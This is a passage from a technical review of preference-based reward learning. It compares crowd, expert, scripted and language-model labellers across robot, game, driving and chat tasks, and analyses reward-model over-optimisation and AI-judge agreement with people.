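The weights can also reveal a minority with a different goal. The researchers simulated 11 labellers who wanted a Hopper robot to move forward and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on either side of a value near zero. In a larger crowd, with 110 labellers in one group and 40 in the other, a clustering program found both groups without help, and labels combined within each group were wrong at most about 1% of the time.

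After further training, the two groups could no longer be told apart. The robot had learned to move forward and jump at the same time, so a clip that was better for one group was usually better for the other. A minority can be detected only when the clips force a choice between its goal and the majority's.

The method would not have worked on the Apple data as it stands, because every labeller has to judge every pair. There, the average participant judged 138 of about 5,600. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid this requirement by learning one trust value $\alpha_k$ for each labeller k along with the reward model:

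$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (R_A - R_B)}}$$

A labeller's trust value rises if their choices fit the learned reward, moves towards zero if the choices are random, and becomes negative if they consistently contradict the reward. A negative value reverses the labeller's votes. Labellers can judge entirely different pairs because their choices are all compared with the same reward model.

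On a simulated sweeping task with three good labellers and one who consistently tended to pick the wrong clip, the method reached about 85% success. RIME, which filters individual labels, reached roughly half that, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. A labeller who is consistently wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task with five labellers and 500 labels, replacing a labeller who guessed with one who was consistently wrong raised the return from 263 to 533.

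All of this depends on the majority being right. In simulations, the method recovered the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one opponent, but never with one reliable labeller and three opponents. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that reversing dissenters' votes may override people who simply want something else. This could happen to the four labellers who wanted a jumping robot.

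### Choosing whom to ask

A single reliability score is too simple to describe someone who judges some clips well and others badly. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers, each reliable on one kind of behaviour and close to guessing on the rest. The researchers used PEBBLE to train agents to balance a pole and to walk.

When the system asked a random teacher about each pair, it scored 396 on balancing and 259 on walking. When it asked the teacher with the most expertise on that pair, it scored 756 and 890. The gain on walking is clear, but the balancing scores varied so much over five runs that the size of the gain on balancing is uncertain.

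Some pairs had no suitable teacher, because the two clips came from different areas of expertise. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoided this and raised the walking score to 950. It also lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the reward model learns little from comparing very similar clips. Favouring pairs of similar clips on which the reward models disagreed gave 939 on walking and 794 on balancing.

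These scores show how much choosing teachers well can help, but the program had direct access to each teacher's expertise. A project with real people would have to estimate expertise from their labels, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts suggest this is difficult.

Even when each teacher's expertise is perfectly known, a less expert teacher can be more useful to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a teacher who never errs prefers A to B whether A is slightly better or far better. A teacher who errs more often on close calls will sometimes choose B if the gap is small and hardly ever if it is large, so the frequency of these mistakes indicates the size of the gap.

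*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the size of the difference in value matters. A program recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. Benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student and theory papers are worth 1. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If they are worth 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. An infallible professor would rank the three kinds of paper in the same order in both cases, so the ranking alone can't show which conference is better.

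In tests on 20 such problems, a program that chose both when to ask and which professor to ask earned more than one that chose only when. The second program usually failed to find the best conference. The problems were tiny, with three kinds of paper, and the program was given each professor's reliability.

The votes in the Apple study also contained information about the size of the difference between two clips. If people err more on close calls, a split of 28 to 22 suggests a small difference, and a split of 50 to 0 suggests a large one. Reducing each set of votes to a majority label discarded this information, which a reward model trained on the vote shares could have used.

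## Recorded robot, game and driving data labelled by crowds and by scripts

In the Apple study, the crowd and the oracle judged the same clips only in the first round, because the policies behaved differently after that. In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed recording and never acts, so researchers can compare human and oracle labels on the same behaviour.

Most offline comparisons have found small gaps between crowd and scripted labels. However, a policy trained on many of these recordings can score well even if the reward is wrong, so a small gap is weaker evidence that the labels are good than it seems.

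### Learning from a recording

1. Researchers take a recording of an agent's behaviour and remove the rewards. What remains is a list of situations, the action taken in each, and what happened next.
2. They draw pairs of segments from the recording, and people or an oracle label them.
3. They fit a reward model to the labels in the usual way.
4. The reward model scores every step of the recording, including the many steps that nobody labelled.
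5. An offline learning algorithm trains a policy on the scored recording.

The policy produces no new clips, so labellers can't correct the reward model's errors when the policy exploits them. But the policy has less opportunity to exploit these errors, because offline algorithms discourage actions whose results are not in the recorded data.

Many of the recordings come from D4RL, a public collection. For its simulated walking robots, "medium" recordings show a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" recordings show what that policy did while it was learning, and "medium-expert" recordings mix medium and expert behaviour. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, and a policy can score above 100.

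### Giving some moments more weight

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per task themselves, so their human labels come from robotics experts. They plotted how often their labels differed from an oracle's and called the rates "quite high" across all tasks, but gave no figures. In one pair from a maze task, the oracle preferred the clip in which the four-legged ant robot got closer to the goal but flipped over, while the human labeller preferred the clip in which it stayed on its feet.

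The standard reward model assumes that people add up the reward over a clip and give every step equal weight. Kim and colleagues doubted this because people are sensitive to remarkable moments. They cite an eye-tracking study in which video-game players reacted more slowly, and moved their eyes more, in situations that could bring a large reward or penalty. Their own model therefore replaces the plain total in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum:

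$$S = \sum_t w_t r_t$$

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produces a reward $r_t$ and a weight $w_t$ for each step t in the clip. The reward can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, while the weight can depend on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. The short-memory teacher in *B-Pref* also weighted steps unequally, but it always favoured the latest ones.

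Suppose that in one clip an ant walks quickly towards the goal and then flips over, earning rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2. In a second clip, a slower ant earns 0.3 at every step. With equal weights, the first clip scores 0.4 and the second 0.3, so the first is better. If the flip has a weight of 0.6 and the other four steps 0.1 each, the first clip scores −0.8 and the second is clearly better. In the trained model, the weights rose sharply when an ant flipped or turned towards the goal. The policy learns only from the rewards, so the weights matter only while the reward model is learning from the labels.

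The table gives average scores over four tasks in each group, with eight runs per task. All the policies used the same offline algorithm.

| Tasks | Standard model, human / oracle labels | Transformer, human / oracle labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze (AntMaze) | 20.2 / 26.3 | 49.4 / 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 / 79.6 | 83.7 / 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm, success rate (%) | 72.8 / 77.3 | 74.7 / 77.6 | 78.6 |

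The transformer raised the AntMaze score from 20 to 49 with human labels, and from 26 to 50 with labels from an oracle that gives every step equal weight. The gain with human labels therefore may not show that people give key moments more weight. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer learns a better-shaped reward because it can use earlier events in the clip, which would help with either kind of label.

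The walking and hopping results show that testing only with an oracle could mislead, because the ranking of the methods depended on who gave the labels. With oracle labels, the standard model did as well as the transformer, and a third model, which remembers earlier steps but weights them equally, scored highest at 85.6. With human labels, the transformer led the third model by 13 points and the standard model by 21. Much of the difference comes from the hopping robot, whose scores varied widely between runs, so the change in ranking could be partly due to chance. The Apple study tested only one method, so it could not show whether rankings depend on the labeller.

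### A hundred workers and an expert check

Kim and colleagues left crowd labels to future work. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected them in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none with experience of reinforcement learning or robotics research, to compare 2,000 pairs of two- to four-second clips for each of about 30 tasks.

The workers had detailed written rules. For the walking robot, they were told to put a normal gait ahead of distance, and to compare distance when both robots walked normally. The researchers also gave them five example labels per task, each with an explanation, and asked them to play each Atari game for at least ten minutes.

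Experts labelled a small set of clips, and the researchers used the experts' labels to discard crowd labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. The researchers also checked labels as they came in and rewrote the instructions where workers had made mistakes.

They tested this procedure on one driving task, a left turn at a junction, for which experts had labelled 300 segments. Accuracy improved when workers saw the examples and again with the filter, reaching 98% agreement with the experts.

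That figure should not be applied to the other tasks. The rules for the left turn were almost precise enough to program: finishing beats not finishing, not crashing beats crashing, and otherwise the faster car wins. Deciding whether a robot hand is "in an abnormal state" takes more judgement. The filter also selects for agreement with the experts, which partly explains the high agreement. It will not remove a misunderstanding that the experts and workers share, and it may remove workers who reasonably disagree with the experts.

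### "Competitive performance"

Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the crowd's labels and on an oracle's, with two kinds of reward model: a simple one that scores each step separately, and a transformer like Kim and colleagues'. They used three offline algorithms. IQL learns only from actions in the recording, CQL lowers its estimates for actions outside it, and TD3BC adds an incentive to imitate it. The table gives their average D4RL scores over three runs. (In their own tables, "Oracle" means training directly on the true reward.)

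| Tasks | Algorithm | Simple model, crowd / oracle | Transformer, crowd / oracle | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 recordings) | IQL | 73.3 / 73.7 | 69.1 / 69.9 | 81.6 |
| | CQL | 50.1 / 50.9 | 55.7 / 52.1 | 78.3 |
| | TD3BC | 51.9 / 74.8 | 71.8 / 63.3 | 76.5 |
| AntMaze (6) | IQL | 55.9 / 58.9 | 56.1 / 57.7 | 57.2 |
| | CQL | 37.1 / 29.3 | 50.1 / 45.6 | 50.7 |
| | TD3BC | 23.8 / 28.4 | 25.4 / 21.6 | 19.3 |
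| Robot hand (9) | IQL | 49.3 / 53.5 | 54.1 / 55.4 | 59.4 |
| | CQL | 40.2 / 42.4 | 42.2 / 41.6 | 2.1 |
| | TD3BC | 1.8 / 2.6 | 5.6 / 5.4 | 14.2 |

The paper concludes that crowd labels achieve "competitive performance" against oracle labels in most environments. This is fair for IQL, where crowd labels are never more than about four points behind. The largest IQL gap is on the robot hand, and nearly all of it comes from a single hammering recording on which the results with crowd labels varied enormously between runs.

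The conclusion does not hold for TD3BC with the simple reward model, where the crowd's labels produced lower scores than the oracle's on all nine locomotion recordings, by an average of 23 points. With the transformer reward model, the same crowd labels produced a score of 71.8, higher than the oracle's. The crowd's labels evidently contained enough information to train a good policy, but the simple model did not extract it in a form that TD3BC could use.

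The table shows the same pattern overall. The oracle's labels did better in eight of the nine rows with the simple model, while the crowd's did better in six of the nine with the transformer. Many of these gaps are tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if people judge clips as a whole and the simple model can't represent such judgements.

The paper also calls crowd labels competitive with hand-designed rewards, but its table supports this claim less well. In locomotion, the true reward beat the crowd's labels with every algorithm and both reward models. Some of the true-reward scores are unreliable. CQL scored about zero with the true reward on three expert recordings of the robot hand, but over 100 with either kind of label, so those runs probably went wrong. TD3BC's true-reward results for the walking robot match IQL's to the last digit, including the spread between runs, which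 looks like a copying mistake.

### Where the crowd did better

The advantage of crowd labels over scripted labels is clearer in the Atari and driving results. These are again averages over three runs, measured by game score for Atari and success rate for driving.

| Task | Crowd | Oracle | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 64.5 | 62.4 | 78.2 |
| Breakout | 33.5 | 3.0 | 79.9 |
| Enduro | 191.5 | 189.5 | 196.9 |
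| Pong | 18.6 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Qbert | 11,302 | 8,171 | 11,013 |
| Driving, straight road | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Driving, left turn | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Driving, others cutting in | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Driving, average | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The crowd's labels gave better results than the oracle's in all five games, but the difference was negligible in three of them, and the oracle's Qbert scores varied a lot. Breakout is the only game where the crowd had a clear advantage. Points in Breakout come only from breaking bricks, so if no brick breaks in either two-second clip, the oracle, unlike a person, can't distinguish a player who returns the ball from one who misses it.

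In 2018, contractors' preference for hitting the ball seemed to spoil the Breakout agent trained on their feedback. The same preference may be harmless offline, because a policy that must stay close to recorded play can't easily learn to miss on purpose. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest more generally that people notice details that a game's score leaves out.

In the driving tasks, most of the crowd's advantage comes from the left turn, probably because of the hand-written reward. This reward adds points for each unit of distance travelled and subtracts 40 for a collision. A clip covers five seconds of driving, and cars in this task averaged about 10 metres a second. If the reward counts distance in metres, a car that covers 50 metres and then crashes scores 10 points more than one that waits for the whole clip. An oracle using this reward would rank the crash higher,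 whereas the crowd's rules put avoiding a collision ahead of speed.

In Yuan and colleagues' illustrated example, the policy trained on the true reward drives into the car in front, while the crowd-trained policy stops and waits. The final measure was success rate, which matched the crowd's rules more closely than it matched the true reward. As with the Ant robot in 2017, a program that followed the crowd's rules might have done just as well.

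### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (June 2026), Yang, Hsu and colleagues reported a much worse result for human labels. They checked two sets of human labels for a task in which a robot hand turns a pen to a target angle. The share of labels that contradicted the true reward was 60% when the recorded data came from human demonstrations and 55% when it came from a policy that imitated such demonstrations.

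These labels do not appear to come from *Uni-RLHF*, although it covers the same two recordings. Yang and colleagues attribute theirs to *Preference Transformer* and describe 100 pairs of 100-step clips for each recording, whereas *Uni-RLHF* has 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips. The *Preference Transformer* paper includes no pen task, so it is unclear who the labellers were, and they may have been experts. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the 98% agreement in *Uni-RLHF*, which was measured on a different task and between workers and experts rather than between workers and a reward.

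Random guesses would contradict the reward about half the time. With 200 labels, guessing would produce at least as many contradictions as these labels did only about 2% of the time, so the labels may be slightly worse than guesses. Yang and colleagues call them "exceptionally noisy", but the contradictions need not be random errors, since the labellers may have had a different idea of good pen handling. The researchers also describe the task's reward as sparse, so many pairs may differ little or not at all in true reward, and they do not explain how they counted ties.

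Policies trained on these labels nevertheless scored well with two methods. Yang and colleagues' own method scored 70 on the first recording and 89 on the second, and an earlier method, DPPO, scored 76 and 75. A third method, LiRE, scored only 5 and 14. For comparison, policies trained with IQL on the true reward scored 78 and 83 in *Uni-RLHF*, apparently on the same scale.

If the contradictions were random errors, 100 labels, 60% of them wrong, would carry about three bits of information, which is far too little to teach a robot hand to turn a pen. Most of the skill must have come from the recording. Yang and colleagues' method first learns from the recording without any reward, then uses the labels to choose among the behaviours it has learned.

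### Good policies from wrong rewards

Before these labelling studies, researchers had found that some offline tasks hardly need a reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in a range of recordings with zero or another constant. For many of these recordings, the resulting policies did as well as or better than policies trained on the true reward. An early version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), described such recordings as ill-suited to reward learning.

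In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and gave many of them a reward of zero, a random reward, or the true reward with its sign reversed. With all three wrong rewards, a hopping robot often moved much better than the policy that had produced its training data, and sometimes better than a robot trained on the true reward.

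The explanation has two parts. First, offline algorithms are pessimistic about situations that the recordings do not cover, so they favour policies that stay in familiar situations for a long time. Second, the recordings are biased towards good behaviour. An episode ends when the hopper falls, so the recordings show nothing after a fall. The robot therefore has to stay upright to remain in familiar situations, and in some hopper recordings the score is almost proportional to how long it does so.

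Assuming the worst about what follows a fall can outweigh even a reversed reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The worst possible future is then worth −100. If good hopping earns −0.5 at every step under the reversed reward, hopping forever is worth −50. An algorithm that makes this assumption will therefore keep hopping.

Expert recordings have a similar effect because an algorithm can stay in familiar situations only by behaving like the expert. Even with wrong rewards, all five algorithms reached expert level on the expert recordings of the walking and cheetah robots.

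The reward matters more when a recording contains many ways to keep going without failing. Wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one on the medium-replay recordings of the hopper and walker, which mix behaviour from many stages of learning. The cheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so learning to survive does little to help it run well. On most of its recordings, wrong rewards did no better than imitation.

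Li, Misra and colleagues found that IQL was more robust to wrong rewards than CQL, which failed almost completely on the walker. They did not test TD3BC. In *Uni-RLHF*, IQL was also the algorithm for which crowd and oracle labels gave the closest results.

### Which recordings can test labels

If crowd and oracle labels produce equal scores, the labels may be equally good, or the recording may make their quality irrelevant. Training on deliberately wrong rewards can separate these explanations. Li, Misra and colleagues propose an index for this:

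$$\text{data bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}})}$$

Here $J^*$ is the best achievable return, and the other terms are the returns of policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of those policies earns 80, the index is 5, and bad labels can cost at most about 20 points. If the worst policy earns 20, the index is 1.25, and the recording is a much better test of labels. (If a wrong reward always gives the best return, the index is infinite.)

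*Uni-RLHF* includes no such control, but its results contain some hints. Three of its nine robot-hand recordings show an expert, and IQL scored over 90 on all three with either kind of label. The paper's list of labelled data omits these three, so their "crowd" scores presumably come from reward models trained on labels for other recordings. On four more, IQL scored below 7 with any labels and below 4 with the true reward. Only the two pen recordings could therefore reveal a difference in label quality. Yuan and colleagues recognised the problem for Atari, where they avoided expert recordings because an agent can do well on them through good imitation alone.

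The cheetah recordings are a better test because survival alone does not help there. With the simple reward model, the oracle's labels beat the crowd's in all nine combinations of cheetah recording and algorithm. Most of the gaps with IQL and CQL were small. On the medium recording with IQL, for example, the score was 47.0 with the oracle's labels and 43.3 with the crowd's, though both scores barely varied between runs. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told workers to put steady running before distance.

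The hopper's medium-replay recording, which also needs a good reward, gave the opposite result. With IQL and the simple reward model, crowd labels led to a score of 87 and oracle labels to 70. With the transformer, the same crowd labels led to a score of 23. Changing the reward model therefore made a difference of 64 points, compared with 17 for changing who gave the labels.

Shin and colleagues made a more demanding recording, of a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. They then used a small number of comparisons to teach the robot to circle the maze anticlockwise. No recorded segment showed a complete circle, so the robot could not have learned this behaviour by imitation and had to learn the goal from the labels.

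Yang and colleagues avoided the D4RL walking tasks because of the survival effect and used exploratory recordings of other simulated robots instead. On the four-legged robot, the performance of every method they tested fell as the share of wrong labels approached 50%. A simulated teacher gave those labels, so the experiment shows that label quality matters on such recordings but not how good a crowd's labels would be.

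## Language models that stand in for crowd workers

A synthetic oracle needs a true reward to compute its labels from, and chat doesn't have one. If a user asks for help with handwriting, or for a speech rewritten as a rap song, an answer is good only if people find it good, and the conversation doesn't include a score for that. A simulated labeller for chat therefore has to model human judgement. If researchers use the same labeller to measure quality, they can't see the labeller's errors.

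A frozen "gold" reward model, like the one Gao and colleagues used, can stand in for crowd workers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a recent version, which learns to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes from readers. It then labels pairs of stories to train smaller reward models, which judge the policy's writing, so the readers' votes influence the policy only through two other models.

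The other option is a simulated annotator, a general-purpose language model prompted to judge answers in place of a person.

### Thirteen simulated annotators and sixteen crowd workers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated annotators so that researchers could develop training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small language model, to imitate 10,000 example answers and used the result as the starting point for their policies. This starting model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and both people and simulated annotators labelled the pairs.

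The human labellers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirty-four of them took a test of 25 pairs on which most of the five student authors had agreed. The researchers hired the 16 who matched the authors best, all on more than 70% of pairs. They could mark a preference as slight but could not call a tie. During the project, the researchers dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker may have been guessing, but removing people who disagree with GPT-4 also makes a crowd look more like a simulator built partly on GPT-4.

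The simulated crowd had 13 annotators. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, all OpenAI models of the time. Their prompts differed in format, worked examples and how many pairs the model judged at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts told the model to prefer long or short answers. To imitate human inconsistency, the system flipped 25% of the training labels. In practice, it assigned half of the labels at random, which has the same effect and halves the cost of querying the models. The mistake teacher in robot tasks also flips labels, but at a rate of 10%.

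A thousand labels cost $300 from the crowd, $12 from the simulated pool and $6 from the pool with flips. The next table compares the quality of these labels. Inconsistency is how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The agreement figure for the pool with flips is calculated from the figure for the pool without flips.

| Source of labels | Agreement with a majority of three workers | Inconsistency |
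|---|---|---|
| Another crowd worker | 66% | 35% |
| Simulated pool | 65% | 26% |
| Simulated pool with 25% flips | about 57% | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 10% |

The simulated pool matched the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another worker did. This is not high, since guessing would give 50%. It is harder to tell whether the remaining disagreement was random. Dubois and colleagues compared the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human ones, and the two differed on 38% of pairs. They call this a low bias, although guessing would give 50% disagreement and voting should already have removed much of the randomness. Some of the 38% comes from noise in the human votes, so the true bias is lower by an unknown amount.

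### The same ranking, but not the same policies

The main test was whether the simulation would rank training methods as people do. The researchers trained each method twice, once on simulated labels and once on labels from crowd workers. Simulated annotators judged the first version and people judged the second. Each version's score was its win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred its answer to Davinci003's.

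Four methods used preference labels. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy on a reward model. Best-of-1,024 draws 1,024 answers from the unchanged starting model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Expert iteration trains the starting model to imitate answers picked in this way. Binary FeedME uses no reward model and trains the starting model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair.

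| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model (10,000 examples) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.98 when the ranking included models that the researchers had not trained, such as GPT-4, and 0.94 without them. The 0.98 is inflated, because almost any sensible judge would put GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA. The 0.94 corresponds to the six rows above, where the rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent systems. Two of those six systems use no preference labels. The other four are in the same order in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is reasonable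 evidence that the simulation can pick the best of a few quite different methods.

A simulation can rank methods correctly without reproducing the policies that human labels produce. Its estimates could be off by a similar amount for every method, which would leave the order unchanged. It could also need different settings, as it did here. The best weight for the penalty that keeps a PPO policy close to its starting model was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones.

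When people judged the policies trained in simulation, the PPO policy trained on the noisy pool won 43% of the time, no better than the 44% of the model it started from, even though it had ranked first in simulation. The PPO policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on the crowd's labels won 55%. A researcher can therefore use the simulation to choose a method, but should then use that method to train a model on human labels.

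The policies' answers also differed in length. After 80 PPO steps, the average had risen from the starting model's 278 characters to 624 with the crowd's labels and 863 with simulated ones. When asked who made Berlin, the simulation-trained policy invented a settlement by the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" and a Roman conquest. The crowd-trained policy gave a shorter answer but wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor.

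Simulated annotators shared people's biases towards longer answers and answers containing lists. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. The bias towards length probably explains why people preferred the small PPO policy to ChatGPT, which had been prompted to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.

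### How inconsistent labels led to over-optimisation

Dubois and colleagues also examined the effect of optimising more heavily for a reward model's score, either by running more PPO steps or by choosing the best of more answers. With the crowd's labels, the win rate rose and then fell. PPO did best after 40 to 80 steps of a possible 390. Best-of-16 won 51% of the time, and best-of-1,024 did no better.

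The simulated pool with flips produced the same rise and fall, but with the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising. Best-of-1,024 also appeared far better than PPO, the reverse of the result with people. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that these methods can safely optimise for much longer than they can. The prompt differed from the pool in being more consistent. It matched people's labels as often as the pool did, so measuring agreement would not have revealed the problem.

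Inconsistent labels can cause over-optimisation because a reward model turns random labelling errors into consistent scoring errors. If only three labels involve a rare feature of answers, a 25% flip rate gives a 16% chance that most of those labels are wrong, and the reward model may then learn to reward a feature that people dislike. After training, it raises the score of every answer with that feature by the same amount, and the policy can learn to produce the feature more often.

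Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers correctly, except for the one in 200 with an overrated feature. These flawed answers have a quality of −1 but get the highest scores.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a flawed one is among them | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 8% | 1.6 |
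| 64 | 27% | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | 99% | −1.0 |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table, while quality rises and then falls sharply. This doesn't happen with a consistent labeller, because even three labels are enough to teach the reward model to score a rare feature correctly by that labeller's own standard.

That last condition matters because in the GPT-4 experiment the same prompt also judged the finished answers. If GPT-4 preferred answers with a trait that people don't like, the policy would learn that trait and the measured win rate would rise. Some over-optimisation may therefore have occurred without showing up in the results.

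To find out which kind of variability mattered, the researchers trained reward models on labels from the single prompt and from the pool, with and without flips. Without flips, the win rate kept rising for both sets of labels, so most of the effect came from the flips, and using 13 different annotators was not enough to produce it.

This supports the explanation less than it seems to. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation, so the simulation was adjusted to show the effect and did not predict it. Over-optimisation also appeared only when the simulated labellers were more inconsistent than people, at 43% against 35%. With 17.5% flips, the pool's inconsistency would have been at least 34%, close to the human level, yet over-optimisation did not appear. Some other property of the human labels probably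 contributed, such as errors that depend on what the answers contain. The researchers propose variability as only part of the cause.

### Replacing the crowd

A simulator built for research should share the crowd's faults, but a developer who only wants a good policy has no reason to copy them and may prefer a better labeller. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a study at Google, compared policies trained on human labels with policies trained on labels from a language model.

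The experiments covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogue, and giving harmless ones. The human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected. For the AI labels, the large model PaLM 2 L judged the same pairs. On most tasks it worked best when it first wrote out its reasoning. It judged each pair in both orders, and the system averaged the results, because language models tend to favour one position. The label was a probability, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. The policies were trained from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

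New human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers without ties, or rated each answer as harmful or harmless.

| Result, judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels beat the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in this table is statistically significant. There was a clear difference in the third task, where evaluators rated as harmless 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. They did not rate these answers for usefulness, so the 88% could include some unhelpful refusals.

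Many of the human harmlessness labels were probably wrong or inconsistent, and the AI labeller probably applied the instruction to choose the safer answer more consistently. With its best prompt, the AI labeller disagreed with the human labels on 28% of pairs. If all of those disagreements were the AI labeller's mistakes, the policy trained on its labels should have been worse than the one trained on human labels, but it wasn't.

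For summaries, Lee and colleagues found that the AI labels matched the human ones 78% of the time, which they compare favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement between people. But they had kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident, whereas the range for agreement between people appears to describe the whole dataset. On equally difficult pairs, the AI labeller's agreement rate might not have been higher.

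A labeller's rate of agreement with people only loosely predicted how well the resulting policy performed. A much smaller labeller agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, yet its policy beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the larger labeller's policy. In a separate test of two policies, however, the one whose labels matched people better won significantly more often.

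Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. Instead, the small labeller scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the policy was rewarded with that score. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with the same labeller and a reward model. Direct scoring avoids the risk of a reward model going out of date or fitting accidental errors, but the policy can still exploit the labeller's own biases.

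In *AlpacaFarm*, by contrast, human labels produced the better policy, by 55% to 50%. One possible reason is that the evaluators apparently came from the same small group of workers who had labelled the training data, which favours a policy trained on their preferences, whereas Google's evaluators had not written the labels.

Developers who want a better judge now often remove the variability that *AlpacaFarm* added. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a large model compare each pair of worked solutions to maths problems eight times. They kept a label only if at least five of the eight judgements agreed, and 85% of pairs passed. This filter removes unstable labels but keeps any mistake that the model makes every time.

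### Where model and human labels differ now

Lambert describes how developers now use AI feedback for preference labels, evaluation, and rewards based on written criteria. Many papers therefore report how well their AI judge matches people. The match is usually better on everyday conversation than it was in 2023. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 74% agreement for GPT-4o on a private set of human judgements and 81% for a much smaller reward model trained on carefully selected preferences. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which concerns replies by an artificial caregiver, a language model's labels matched the human majority on 81% of 400 pairs.

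Comparisons with a majority can make a model look better than a person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56% of the time, while the model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. If all labellers were equally reliable on every pair, 56% agreement would mean that each matched the view of a large crowd on 67% of pairs. The model's lead over a single labeller is therefore probably closer to 5 points than to 16.

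Agreement rates depend on whether researchers include ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a human benchmark from 2023 in which people agreed on 63% of comparisons with ties included and 81% without them.

People tend to call more ties than capable models do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a policy before and after training. The majority of four AI judges preferred the trained version on 63% of items and the original on 13%, leaving 24% without a winner. Non-expert human labellers preferred the trained version on 51% and the original on 9%, leaving 40% without a winner. Among the items with a winner, the trained policy won 83% of the time with AI judges and 85% with people, so the two groups agreed almost exactly on the overall direction.

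How often a model calls a tie depends heavily on the model and the question. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called a tie in 14% to 18% of comparisons, while one small model did so in up to 92%. Larger models called fewer ties but chose the first argument more often than the second, whereas people chose each about equally. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two-thirds of pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, it nearly always chose one. Such a forced choice can be worse for reward learning than a tie, as with the oracle in robot tasks, and the choice may depend on a surface feature such as position or length.

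A model judge can also be more or less lenient than an expert. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B recognised all the research proposals that experts considered sound but only 5% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 74% of the sound proposals and 56% of the unsound ones. Leniency matters most when the model scores answers one at a time, because equal leniency towards both answers cancels out in a comparison.

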